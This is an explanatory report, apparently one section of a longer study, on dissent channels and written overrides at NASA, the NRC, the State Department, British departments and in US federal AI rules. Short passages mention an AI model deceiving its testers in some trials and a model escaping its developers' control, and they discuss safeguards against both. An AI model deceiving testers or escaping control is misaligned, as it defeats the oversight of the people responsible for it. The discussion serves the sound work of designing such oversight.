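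Isaacman said the leadership failures went "right up to the administrator", then Bill Nelson, and that he could not understand why top leadership had not been directly involved. Isaacman was criticising his predecessor, so his account calls for some caution. But if he is right, the last stage of NASA's appeal process was missing when people most needed it. Charlie Precourt, a member of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, argued that if NASA had declared a mishap or close call soon after docking, it would have been much clearer who was deciding what.

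### The Voyager Declaration

In July 2025, NASA staff used the dissent procedure to defend the technical authority. Stand Up for Science's *The NASA Voyager Declaration* reproduces what they called their formal dissent, a letter to Sean Duffy, then interim administrator. Leaders had suggested changes to technical authority at a staff meeting on 25 June. The signatories objected to any change "driven by anything other than safety and mission assurance" and feared that the real motive was to prepare for budget cuts. They also described a "culture of organizational silence" that was undoing the lessons of Columbia.

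Scientific American (2025) reported that 156 of the first 287 signatories were anonymous. NASA's rules promise that dissenters will face no retribution, but these 156 did not trust that promise enough to give their names. They had some reason for distrust, since the head of the Environmental Protection Agency had put more than 100 signatories of a similar letter on leave. The NASA signatories were self-selected and included former employees, so the number who stayed anonymous doesn't show how common this distrust was at NASA.

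The letter did not fit the procedure well. Most of it opposed cancelling missions, cutting staff and ending diversity programmes, so critics could easily treat the whole document as a policy argument. An anonymous dissenter cannot agree a statement of facts with the other side or receive a personal reply. The signatories went straight to Duffy because he was the last step in the chain and the problems affected the whole agency. That was reasonable, but it left them with nobody inside NASA to appeal to.

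It also revealed a weakness in the design. Technical authority comes from the administrator through NASA's own directives, so an administrator who wants to weaken it can largely do so by rewriting them. The arrangement protects an engineer from a project manager much better than it protects engineers as a group from the administrator.

Budget cuts can weaken technical authority without any change to the rules, because it depends on experienced engineers with time to check other people's work. According to NASA, the safety panel's annual report for 2025 listed technical authority, the workforce and budgets among the agency's biggest challenges. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that the panel feared the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed for its Moon missions.

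### Normalised deviance in AI development

In a September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are vulnerable to the same drift. They cite commercial pressure, false reassurance from past success, internal divisions that keep safety findings from decision-makers, and weak outside oversight. Each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter tests on the next one. Developers also write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

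Their main recommendation resembles NASA's technical authority but goes further. Safety staff would report outside the chain of command that is under pressure to release a product. They could delay or halt a release, and that chain could not overrule them. Developers would have to document safety objections, answer them in writing and provide an independent route for escalating them. A company would need fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models and before each stage of a release. Outside evaluators would have their own funding, access that did not depend on the developer's cooperation, and the right to publish.

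The paper's account of NASA ends with Challenger, but Starliner is a better test of these proposals, because by 2024 NASA already had a separate technical authority and a written dissent procedure. They did not stop the agency from launching a crew on Starliner despite a thruster problem it had seen twice before. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) also applies the lessons of past disasters to AI, and warns that organisations can perform safety procedures as rituals without reducing risk. It recommends senior posts for safety staff and, more unusually, rewards for "curmudgeons" who habitually look for what is wrong.

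Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so their cases cannot show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. They also concede that safety researchers' resignations and repeated revisions of safety policies could be signs of companies learning. They propose checking whether a company's policies change in response to new safety information, which would suggest learning, or loosen in response to competitors, which would suggest drift.

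The comparison with rockets is weakest on measurement. An engineer can measure the erosion on an O-ring, and a thruster has a temperature range that it should not exceed. NASA's waivers depend on written requirements like these, but a general AI model often has no agreed failure limit. If a model deceives its testers in two trials out of 1,000, nobody has settled whether that is a defect to fix before release.

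Barkett and colleagues think this difference makes the danger greater, because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That is fair, but the difference also makes their remedy harder to apply, because a safety officer with no limit to enforce can only offer a judgement against the product manager's. To copy NASA, a developer would have to write down its limits before testing began and put someone outside the product team in charge of them.

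AI developers can at least collect far more experience than NASA could. After *n* uses without a particular failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. That limit is about 12 per cent for 24 shuttle flights and three in a million for a million uses of an AI model. This holds only if someone would have noticed the failure and future uses resemble past ones, and a more capable model, or an old one with new permissions, may behave differently.

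## Formal dissent channels at the US nuclear regulator and State Department

NASA's technical authorities can hold up a project by refusing to sign. Most employees who see a danger don't have that power, so some agencies offer them a dissent channel, a formal internal procedure for lodging an objection to which the agency must give a reasoned reply. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), distinguishes channels that only report an objection to leaders from channels that also investigate and resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel is of the first kind, and the Differing Professional Opinion process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, is of the second.

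### How a differing professional opinion works

The NRC created its formal dissent process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The current directive, NRC (2023), lets employees and contractors challenge an established technical, legal or policy position connected with the agency's mission. Commissioners and people in confidential or policy-making posts cannot file. Staff who object to a draft use a separate Non-Concurrence Process, which dates from 2006.

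Filers normally have to try talking to managers before submitting a form that sets out the agency's position, their own view, what could happen if the agency does not change course, and alternatives. They can also name people they would like on the review panel, in order of preference. Filers who want to stay unknown can ask a manager, or the official who runs the programme, to file for them and relay messages. The NRC warns that it cannot guarantee secrecy, and it does not accept a filing if nobody knows who the filer is.

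The panel normally has three members, one of them chosen from the filer's list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office. No member should have authority over the filer, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position. The panel and the filer first agree a written summary of the issues, which sets the limits of the review.

The NRC's targets are 10 business days to screen the filing, 10 to attempt a quick informal settlement, 10 to appoint the panel, 75 for its report and 30 for a decision:

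10 + 10 + 10 + 75 + 30 = 135 business days

That is about six months, and the agency can extend it.

The head of the office or region that issued the disputed document normally makes the decision, and the independent panel's report is not binding. The Department of Energy modelled its process partly on the NRC's, but according to POGO, a decision-maker there needs a senior official's approval to depart from the panel's recommendations. At the NRC, the decision-maker must give the filer a written decision detailed enough for an independent reader to follow the reasoning.

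Employees, but not contractors, then have 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the executive director for operations, the agency's top career official, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The target for deciding an appeal is 77 business days. No new panel is required, and the decision is final. A case that goes through appeal can therefore take 227 business days, more than ten months, without missing a target.

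The NRC keeps the case file for 30 years. A filer can ask the agency to publish it, with or without the filer's name, but the decision-maker makes the final decision on what to release. When an office sends the commissioners a document that is the subject of a filing, it must enclose the case file. This rule makes it much harder to remove an objection before it reaches the commissioners, as Australian officials could do with the legal objection to Robodebt in papers going to Cabinet.

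### The generator at Palo Verde

Troy Pruett, the director of reactor projects in one of the NRC's four regions, used the process to challenge decisions about Unit 3 of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. One of the unit's emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if the plant loses outside electricity, was out of action. The NRC had amended the plant's licence to let the reactor run without it, first for up to 21 days and then for up to 62.

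The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* reports that Pruett thought both approvals departed from the agency's regulations, procedures and practices. One of the people he had suggested joined the panel, and management chose the other three members. The panel "was not unanimous" in concluding that the NRC should have approved the amendments. A filer's nominee can be outvoted on a panel like this, but can still put a second expert's disagreement on record.

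The agency issued its decision in June 2017. In a response quoted by POGO, Pruett complained that senior executives had called such filings "nuclear bombs" and had said that managers who filed them made staff distrust management.

The process was unlikely to stop an approval like this one in time. Even the current target of 135 business days is about three times as long as the 62 days for which the NRC had let the reactor run. The process could still establish whether the approval had been a mistake, and perhaps improve the next one. Managers can act at once on a filing that appears to raise an immediate danger, but they first have to agree that the danger is immediate.

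An appeal can lead to changes even after an objection is rejected. In 2019 the NRC rejected an employee's objection about reactor fuel, then clarified its policies and processes after he appealed. The executive director told him that "several important changes" had been made or would follow.

### Few filings and no count of results

From 2010 to 2018, the NRC received an average of just over three differing professional opinions and almost 15 non-concurrences a year. There seems to be no published count of how many changed an outcome. POGO says it is not uncommon for dissent at the NRC to change or clarify policy, but it found few public success stories across the six agencies it studied.

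For an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, Harrison (2018) collected more than 400 concerns about the NRC's two formal dissent processes and checked them against the agency's tracking systems. The data confirmed complaints about delay, since most cases between 2005 and 2013 had taken 200 to 300 days against a target of 120. The data did not cover the other concerns, so the NRC may not have known whether those were justified. The people interviewed widely agreed that the NRC would keep both processes even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to be heard.

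People who filed dissents mostly worried about whether the processes worked, and decision-makers about how many staff hours they took. Harrison called reconciling the two the biggest challenge of the project. POGO judged that the resulting 20 recommendations aimed mainly to settle disputes earlier and reduce the burden on managers. One would let a decision-maker close a filing without a panel, for instance when it repeated an old issue and contained nothing new. That is reasonable for a repeated complaint, but a manager tired of hearing about a problem may be too quick to decide that a filing contains nothing new.

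### What NRC staff said about retaliation

The agency's own study of reprisals, released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), shows that the share of employees who thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC rose from 45 per cent in 1998 to 77 per cent in 2015. But in 2015 about a third believed that using either formal dissent process harmed a career, and about half did not know whether it did. Sixty-two per cent were willing to use the processes and 15 per cent were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82 per cent cited fear of negative consequences, so this fear deterred about 12 per cent of all respondents. The true figure may be higher, because nobody asked the undecided for their reasons.

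The results from people who had filed look much worse. POGO reports that every respondent to a 2016 survey of filers had experienced some negative consequence, such as exclusion from meetings or career opportunities. However, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) includes a page that the NRC had redacted from the study, and every 2016 answer on it was either 0 or 100 per cent, which could mean there was only one respondent. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, says more than one filer told him privately that they had answered the survey and reported negative consequences. The 2013 survey seems to have had nine respondents. These surveys are good evidence that some filers felt punished, but they cannot show how common this was.

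Performance ratings are better evidence of retaliation than employees' memories. In 2010 the NRC's inspector general looked into complaints from people who had used the Non-Concurrence Process and found that several had received lower ratings in the next period, but could not establish that filing was the cause. The study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. It suggested that employees might expect disbelief, inaction or more retaliation if they reported reprisal, and noted that the inspector general could pass a complaint back to the managers it was about.

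In 2018 the NRC had no specific procedure for investigating reprisals against people who raised differing views. It has since created one, which its human resources office runs. POGO objects that a human resources office may have been involved in the decision an employee is complaining about. Congress required the NRC to report on how it was carrying out its response to the study, and the NRC did so.

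### The State Department's Dissent Channel

William Rogers, secretary of state during part of the Vietnam War, found that he was not getting accurate information about what was happening there. Leaks were also increasing. In 1971 the State Department created the Dissent Channel. William Macomber, a senior official in the department, said of dissent that "we want to keep it in the house".

Any American citizen whom the department employs directly can send a message through the channel, as could direct employees of the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The message bypasses the sender's superiors and goes to the policy planning staff in the secretary's office, and the sender normally gets a reply within 60 days. No panel examines the message, and the reply may only restate existing policy. Joseph Cassidy, who used the channel to challenge the embassy's political strategy in Iraq,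 could not recall getting a formal reply. He later heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks".

Department policy forbids retaliation and makes the inspector general responsible for investigating it. In 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the ambassador to Ireland, retaliated against two subordinates who had used the channel to oppose a visa for the leader of Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Provisional IRA. The inspector general upheld their complaint and the secretary of state reprimanded her, but she kept her job. The department dismisses foreign service officers who are not promoted in time, so a supervisor can seriously harm an officer's career with a lukewarm appraisal that nobody could prove was retaliation.

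State Department staff used the dissent channel only five to ten times a year in its first half-century, apart from a surge in the late 1970s. Some messages had an effect. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes complained that responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan was confused, and his professional association credits him with making the department's leaders reconsider how they organised the work.

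### The Kabul cable

On 13 July 2021, 23 American staff at the embassy in Kabul sent a cable through the Dissent Channel. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the cable warned of rapid Taliban advances and a possible collapse soon after 31 August, the deadline for American troops to leave, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuation. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

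The channel worked as its rules required. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that he had read the cable and replied. He said it had not predicted a collapse before the withdrawal, and that some of the steps it proposed were already under way. On 14 July the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but the cable had been sent only the day before and is unlikely to have prompted them.

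Two of the five steps therefore worked well, because the warning was voiced and it reached the top. It is much harder to judge whether Blinken weighed it properly, because nobody had to test the embassy's forecast against the more optimistic ones or explain to an outsider why the evacuation should not go faster. The deadline for a reply also gave little protection, since sixty days from 13 July was 11 September, nearly four weeks after Kabul fell.

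The House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the cable in 2023, and Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters. After the committee's chairman threatened him with contempt, he let members read a version without the signatories' names. Henry Kissinger used a similar argument in 1975 to withhold from Congress a memo by Thomas Boyatt, who had criticised American policy before the Turkish invasion of Cyprus. Kissinger persuaded a committee to accept instead a text that mixed Boyatt's words with other material.

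An NRC panel of three specialists can examine whether a licence amendment followed the rules. A similar panel reviewing the Kabul cable could have checked how many people the embassy was processing and how long the rest would take, but it could not have determined in July how long the Afghan army would hold out. Neither the NRC's process nor the State Department's gives the dissenter power to stop anything. The NRC's is better for questions that evidence can answer, provided there is time, and the State Department's is better at getting a judgement quickly to the person in charge.

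### Both channels in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, people who had worked at the NRC still thought its dissent process needed improvement. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a workshop held that June for former commissioners, senior leaders and staff. One of its four sessions covered how to improve the process for differing professional opinions, concurrence and dealings with the agency's lawyers.

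The NRC was by then beginning a large revision of its rules under an executive order from President Trump. In a letter of 18 September 2026, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), members of Congress counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the revision. They questioned whether the agency had assessed the combined effect on safety, and singled out a plan to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". They gave the NRC's chairman 15 days to provide information including non-concurrences filed by staff. Non-concurrences are the right documents to request, because most of the argument over a new rule should happen before the agency settles its position, and staff can file a differing professional opinion only after that.

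At the State Department, more than 700 diplomats and aid officials signed a message in early 2025 protesting the freeze on foreign aid and the dismantling of USAID. The government went ahead, and on 1 July the department took over what remained of the agency's programmes. When POGO examined the department's dissent channel in 2020, the department published neither the number of messages nor their contents, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether staff have since become more or less willing to use it.

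On 30 June 2025, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a "declaration of dissent" addressed to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin. It accused the agency of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters and of promoting a culture of fear. Within days the EPA accused the signatories of undermining the administration's agenda and put about 140 of them on leave while it investigated them. It later dismissed some. An employer has more reason to object to a public letter than to a private memo, and the declaration was partly an argument about policy. But the suspensions help explain why so many signatories of NASA's Voyager Declaration stayed anonymous.

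### A channel for a government AI project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what would happen if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking) into a single project under its control. She takes no position on whether it should. One of the safeguards she proposes is a dissent channel for technical staff, including contractors, to resolve objections as well as report them.

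She models her proposal on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The project's internal auditors could sit on the review panels, a surrogate could represent a dissenter who wanted to stay anonymous, and the dissenter could appeal. She warns that fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using existing channels, even though most agencies forbid retaliation. Citing the Project On Government Oversight, she says nobody has tested whether federal whistleblower law covers the use of a dissent channel, and she recommends that Congress pass a law to protect it.

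A six-month review would be useless if a model were about to escape its developers' control. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a separate emergency system, based on one that American intelligence agencies use to alert the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also let any technical employee briefly halt a training run, but extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior staff. She acknowledges that someone could use this power for sabotage, and suggests that staff could instead request a pause, if reviewers could respond fast enough.

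Some of what makes the NRC's process credible would be hard to copy. A secret project could not publish its case files, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it treated dissenters fairly. The surrogate would also offer less protection than it seems to. If only four people have seen a worrying test result, an unsigned objection about it must come from one of them. And if the project copied the NRC's choice of decision-maker, the head of the team that built a model could rule on an objection to it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority over major decisions, and that board could hear appeals.

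### What low use can and cannot show

Former senior officials told POGO that staff may rarely use dissent channels because they feel comfortable objecting less formally. Many employees instead cited fear and futility. The number of filings cannot show which explanation is right. For example, two agencies could each have 100 serious disagreements and three filings a year. In the first, managers settle 96 disagreements in conversation, which leaves one unresolved objection that nobody filed. In the second, managers settle only 40, and fear keeps staff from filing 57 of the other 60.

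A change in the number of filings is also hard to interpret. Filings may rise because staff trust the process more or because managers have stopped listening. Harrison concluded that neither a rise nor a fall measures how well the NRC's processes work.

A rarely used dissent channel handles only a small part of an agency's disagreements and leaves little evidence about how well it treats the people who use it. Low use may also discourage further use, since colleagues can more easily guess who filed when there are only three filings a year. Easy access to leaders does not always explain low use. A former senior USAID official said employees seldom needed the agency's dissent channel because they could easily reach its leaders. But the channel was also open to contractors, who outnumbered employees and had no such access, and it still received only a handful of messages a year. POGO thought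 poor publicity was one possible reason.

To learn which kind of agency it is, an agency could survey its staff anonymously, asking whether they had raised a serious safety objection in the past year that nobody resolved, and whether they had then filed it. One in four such objections would have gone unfiled in the first imaginary agency, compared with 19 in 20 in the second.

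## Written overrides: British ministerial directions and American AI waivers

A dissent channel entitles an employee to a reply. British spending rules go further by requiring a leader who overrules a formal objection to sign an order to proceed. That order is a written override, a signed record that a decision-maker was warned and chose to go ahead. American agencies also need a signature before they use AI for decisions that seriously affect people, but the official who signs may not be overruling anyone.

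### The duty to object

The permanent secretary, the top official in each British department, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for what the department spends. The Treasury sets four tests for spending, according to the Institute for Government. The first two are regularity, which means having the legal power and Parliament's consent to spend the money, and propriety, which means meeting the standards of conduct expected of public bodies. The spending must also offer value for money and be feasible.

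If a plan fails any of the four and the minister still wants it, the permanent secretary must ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The permanent secretary then carries out the plan, and the minister is responsible for it. According to the government's collection *Ministerial Directions*, the presumption since 2011 has been that departments publish these orders.

Most of the arguing happens before a minister signs a direction. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that a permanent secretary's concerns lead to "a long period of vigorous argument" with the minister. If the minister then issues a direction, it protects the official in front of a parliamentary committee. Durrant points out in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* that many disputes end without a direction, because ministers who hear that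 a policy may be poor value or unworkable normally choose something else.

### Kids Company

Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable young people that had admirers in successive governments. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2015) found that it received at least £42 million from central government between 1996 and 2015. In April 2015 the Cabinet Office gave it £4.265 million on condition that it overhaul its finances. By June the charity wanted another £3 million.

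On 26 June Richard Heaton, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, advised against paying the grant because he thought the charity was unlikely to meet its conditions, according to Civil Society's *Cabinet Office ministers overruled their top civil servant* (2015). Three days later the ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay. In their letter, *Kids Company* (2015), they acknowledged his doubts about value for money, praised the charity's "inspirational work" and said that promised changes to its leadership gave it a realistic chance of survival. The government published the letters on 16 July. The charity closed in August, soon after it received the money.

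In *Firm direction*, Freeguard of the Institute for Government quoted a colleague who called this "rapid vindication" of Heaton's request. It is less clear that events proved Heaton's forecast right, because in 2021 a High Court judge concluded that the charity's restructuring would probably have succeeded if unfounded allegations of sexual assault had not emerged that summer.

The letters showed what the ministers had known. In the Robodebt case, investigators took years to establish this. MPs could therefore go straight to judging the decision, and they concluded that ministers should not have overruled the advice, according to Civil Service World's *Kids Company collapse*.

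The same case shows how long officials can go without using the procedure. Civil Service World's *Kids Company* reported that Heaton's request was the first any accounting officer had made in all the years of the charity's public funding. Officials did have doubts. Civil Service World's *Civil servants raised Kids Company concerns “all the time”* takes its headline from Tim Loughton, a former education minister. But raising a concern in a meeting doesn't commit anyone to act, and the formal objection covered only £3 million of the £42 million. When two permanent secretaries appeared before the Public Accounts Committee, its members were told at the outset that such officials are supposed to stand up to ministers and, if necessary, demand a direction.

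### The Rwanda asylum scheme

In April 2022 Boris Johnson's government announced a plan to send some asylum seekers to Rwanda, which would take legal responsibility for them and decide their claims. Matthew Rycroft, permanent secretary at the Home Office, assessed the plan in *Letter from Matthew Rycroft to Rt Hon Priti Patel (accessible)* (Rycroft, 2022), dated 13 April. The home secretary, Priti Patel, signed her direction the same day (Patel, 2022, *Response from Rt Hon Priti Patel to Matthew Rycroft (accessible)*), and the government published the plan the next day.

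Rycroft objected only to the policy's value for money. He was satisfied that it was "regular, proper and feasible", The London Economic reported. He accepted that deterring illegal crossings could save a lot of money, but he did not have enough evidence that the scheme would deter anyone. Dunton (2022), in *Rwanda asylum scheme will boost Home Office staff wellbeing, Patel says*, put the initial cost at £120 million and quoted Rycroft calling its value for money "highly uncertain".

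In *What the Home Secretary’s Ministerial Direction on Rwanda signifies* (Green, 2022), the legal commentator David Allen Green wrote that a direction means the most senior official is concerned enough to want the minister to take responsibility for the decision. It does not by itself mean that a proposal is wrong, unworkable or unlawful, and Green warned against treating it as proof of a bad policy, as critics were quick to do with the Rwanda direction.

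What happened next exposed a weakness. In November 2022 Rycroft told MPs that the cost had reached £140 million and that he still could not find any evidence of deterrence, as Markson (2022) reported. In a letter to two committees in December 2023, Rycroft (2023) disclosed that Britain had paid Rwanda another £100 million that April and expected to pay £50 million more. The original direction covered all of it. Patel's signature therefore authorised

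140 + 100 + 50 = £290 million

or more than twice the figure reported when she signed. Nobody had to sign again as the bill grew and the evidence Rycroft had wanted failed to appear. The chairs of both committees complained that Parliament had not had enough information about the spending, in the House of Commons' *UK-Rwanda Migration and Economic Development Partnership* (2023).

### What the count measures

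The Institute for Government counted 55 ministerial directions between 1990 and February 2015, just over two a year. Only five came after the May 2010 general election. Ministers issued seven in 2018, five in 2019 and 19 in 2020, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

Most of the record number of directions in 2020 were for supporting businesses through the pandemic, when officials could not show that emergency schemes would be good value and ministers could not wait until they could. Others let two departments exceed their spending limits. An official and a minister could agree entirely about a payment of that kind and still need a direction to make it, so the increase does not mean that ministers had become more reckless. Durrant thought it understandable in a crisis but did not want ministers to get used to it.

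In calmer years, a rise or fall in the number of directions is as hard to interpret as a change in the number of dissent filings. The total also leaves out every plan that a minister dropped rather than sign a direction. A better measure would count how many permanent secretaries told a minister that they would need a direction, and record what the minister did next.

The published total may also be incomplete, because directions can be confidential. HM Treasury has told Parliament that when a direction has to stay confidential, the accounting officer shows it, and the request for it, to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and the relevant departmental committee. Confidentiality can be justified, since announcing that a bailout is poor value might frighten off the creditors of the organisation it is meant to save. When an MP asked whether ministers had issued any confidential directions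 since July 2024, Murray (2026), answering for the Treasury in *Ministerial Powers*, said the department does not publish that information.

### Why a signature can change a decision

Consider an invented minister who would gain 10 units of political credit from launching a scheme, and who would lose 100 if the scheme failed and people blamed her for it. Let *p* be her own estimate of the chance of failure and *b* the chance that she gets the blame if it does fail. She goes ahead if

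10 > 100 × *p* × *b*, or *p* < 0.1/*b*

Without a record, the minister can say that nobody warned her, so suppose *b* is only 0.3. She will accept any risk of failure up to 33 per cent. If a published direction raises *b* to 0.9, she will accept only 11 per cent. Having to sign the direction therefore deters her from schemes with a risk between 11 and 33 per cent, without the official needing a veto, and she remains free to launch safer ones.

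The example also shows when a signature will do little to deter a minister. A minister who sincerely puts the risk at 5 per cent signs either way, and Letwin and Hancock did say they thought the charity could survive. If the direction is secret, or the failure will come after the minister has moved on, *b* falls and the deterrent weakens. The 100 units are the minister's own loss, which may bear little relation to the harm other people suffer.

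The procedure also affects how officials behave. An official who fails to object can end up sharing the blame, which is a reason to ask for a direction even when asking is awkward, but also a reason to ask too often. A minister who receives a formal objection with every proposal will soon stop reading the objections closely.

### Safety, and the official's job

All four tests concern the use of public money. A policy could be legal, affordable and workable but still endanger the people it affects, and the permanent secretary would then have no duty to seek a direction. An official with a safety warning can try to present it as a problem of feasibility or value for money, but some dangers are hard to describe in those terms. The published objection to the Rwanda policy was about whether it would save money. In November 2023 the Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because refugees sent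 to Rwanda faced a real risk of being returned to countries where they would be persecuted.

Asking for a direction did not end either man's career. Heaton was about to become permanent secretary at the Ministry of Justice when Kids Company closed, and Rycroft was still running the Home Office twenty months after he wrote to Patel. Two cases are too few to show that objecting is safe. A direction protects an official only from blame for the spending, not from losing the job, so a permanent secretary may still worry, as Australian secretaries on fixed-term contracts do, that a minister will hold the objection against them.

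Olly Robbins's dismissal over Peter Mandelson's vetting is a poor example of that danger, because nothing suggests that Starmer was punishing him for a formal objection to ministers. PoliticsHome's *Keir Starmer Sacks Foreign Office Permanent Secretary Over Mandelson Vetting Row* (2026) reported that the Foreign Office had cleared Mandelson although he had failed the vetting, so Robbins's own department had overruled a warning. The case does show that a prime minister who loses confidence in a permanent secretary can remove him quickly.

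Starmer had also overridden advice. The Institute for Government notes that the Cabinet Office's ethics team had set out the risks of the appointment for him, and that he didn't wait for the vetting to finish, though he could have. He did not have to sign a direction because the decision was about a person rather than spending.

*Keir Starmer and Olly Robbins*, a post on ukcivilservant, a blog about the civil service, says that Robbins never saw the vetting agency's report and did not know that it had rated Mandelson a "high concern", because a colleague had given him an oral summary instead. If that is right, Robbins was responsible for overriding a warning he had not read, and a signature from him would have shown only that he had heard a summary of it.

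### The American rules for high-impact AI

American rules on government AI address this problem directly. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum issued in April 2025 by the director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), still governed agencies' AI policies in October 2026. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. It presumes that uses such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who keeps a benefit are high-impact.

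Before using such a system, an agency must test it in realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, data, costs and possible harms. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system then reviews the assessment. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who will accept the risk, who must sign. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a human review and an appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this for systems already in use or stop using them.

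Sending the reviewer's comments to the person who signs prevents a colleague from softening them first. The American written record also covers safety and rights, which the British tests leave out. The American signature is weaker in other respects. A British minister signs because a named official has formally objected, whereas an American official signs every time, even when the reviewer found nothing wrong, and people pay less attention to papers they sign routinely. Agencies have to report publicly whether a review took place, but not what the reviewer wrote.

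The person signing may also be quite junior. A ministerial direction forces a dispute up to a minister, while the memo tells agencies to let trained officials accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". This can help because someone close to a system may understand it better than the agency head. But an AI leader at the Department of Veterans Affairs told the department's inspector general that staff had read the guidance as telling them to push risk management down as far as was reasonable, U.S. Medicine reported. In June 2026 the inspector general found that the department had given clinicians AI chat tools without proper oversight, creating risks for patients, according to FedScoop.

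An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a required step for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must tell OMB about the waiver within 30 days and must recertify it every year. A similar annual check would have made successive British home secretaries review the Rwanda direction.

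Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it. If a system is too sensitive to disclose, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires them to publish how many systems have waivers and how many requirements are waived for each. The memo creates a conflict by also making the chief AI officer responsible for promoting AI in the agency. At NASA, by contrast, the people who judge a safety risk are supposed to have no stake in the schedule.

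The memo exempts small pilots from the rules if the chief AI officer approves them, and it does not apply to AI within national security systems. It also does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would not have needed an assessment.

### Few waivers and many exemptions

OMB appears to have published no total for waivers, and few are known. When the April 2026 deadline passed, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply. Most agencies' lists of AI uses did not mention waivers, and the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. That waiver let Los Alamos National Laboratory skip the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, which the department did not class as high-impact.

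The true number could be higher. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four agencies and listed existing waivers at two of them as "undisclosed": the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing. The other two agencies expected to grant none.

Agencies can avoid the requirements more easily by deciding that a system is not high-impact, so the low number doesn't show that they are meeting every requirement. Around the deadline, the Energy department removed the high-impact label from two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. Agencies across the government reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and labelled roughly 430 of them (12 per cent) high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per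 OMB* reported that they listed another 110 that the rules presume to be high-impact but that officials had decided were not. That is about one exemption for every four systems that kept the label.

Many of these decisions may be correct. For example, an assistant that helps staff draft emails does not decide who gets a benefit. The problem is the phrase "principal basis", because an agency can nearly always say that a person made the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the rules, would prefer to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to establish. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside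 the stricter category. However, OMB's memo lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to fall inside it.

A new DHS policy goes further than the government-wide waivers. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October that the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the policy's requirements, including the ban on using AI for improper mass surveillance. Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, which is a real limit. But Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the policy requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date. OMB's reporting rules apply to waivers of OMB's own minimum practices, so a waiver of the department's surveillance ban might never become public.

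### Grok at the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into classified systems. Officials at several agencies had raised concerns about its safety and reliability in the preceding months, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026).

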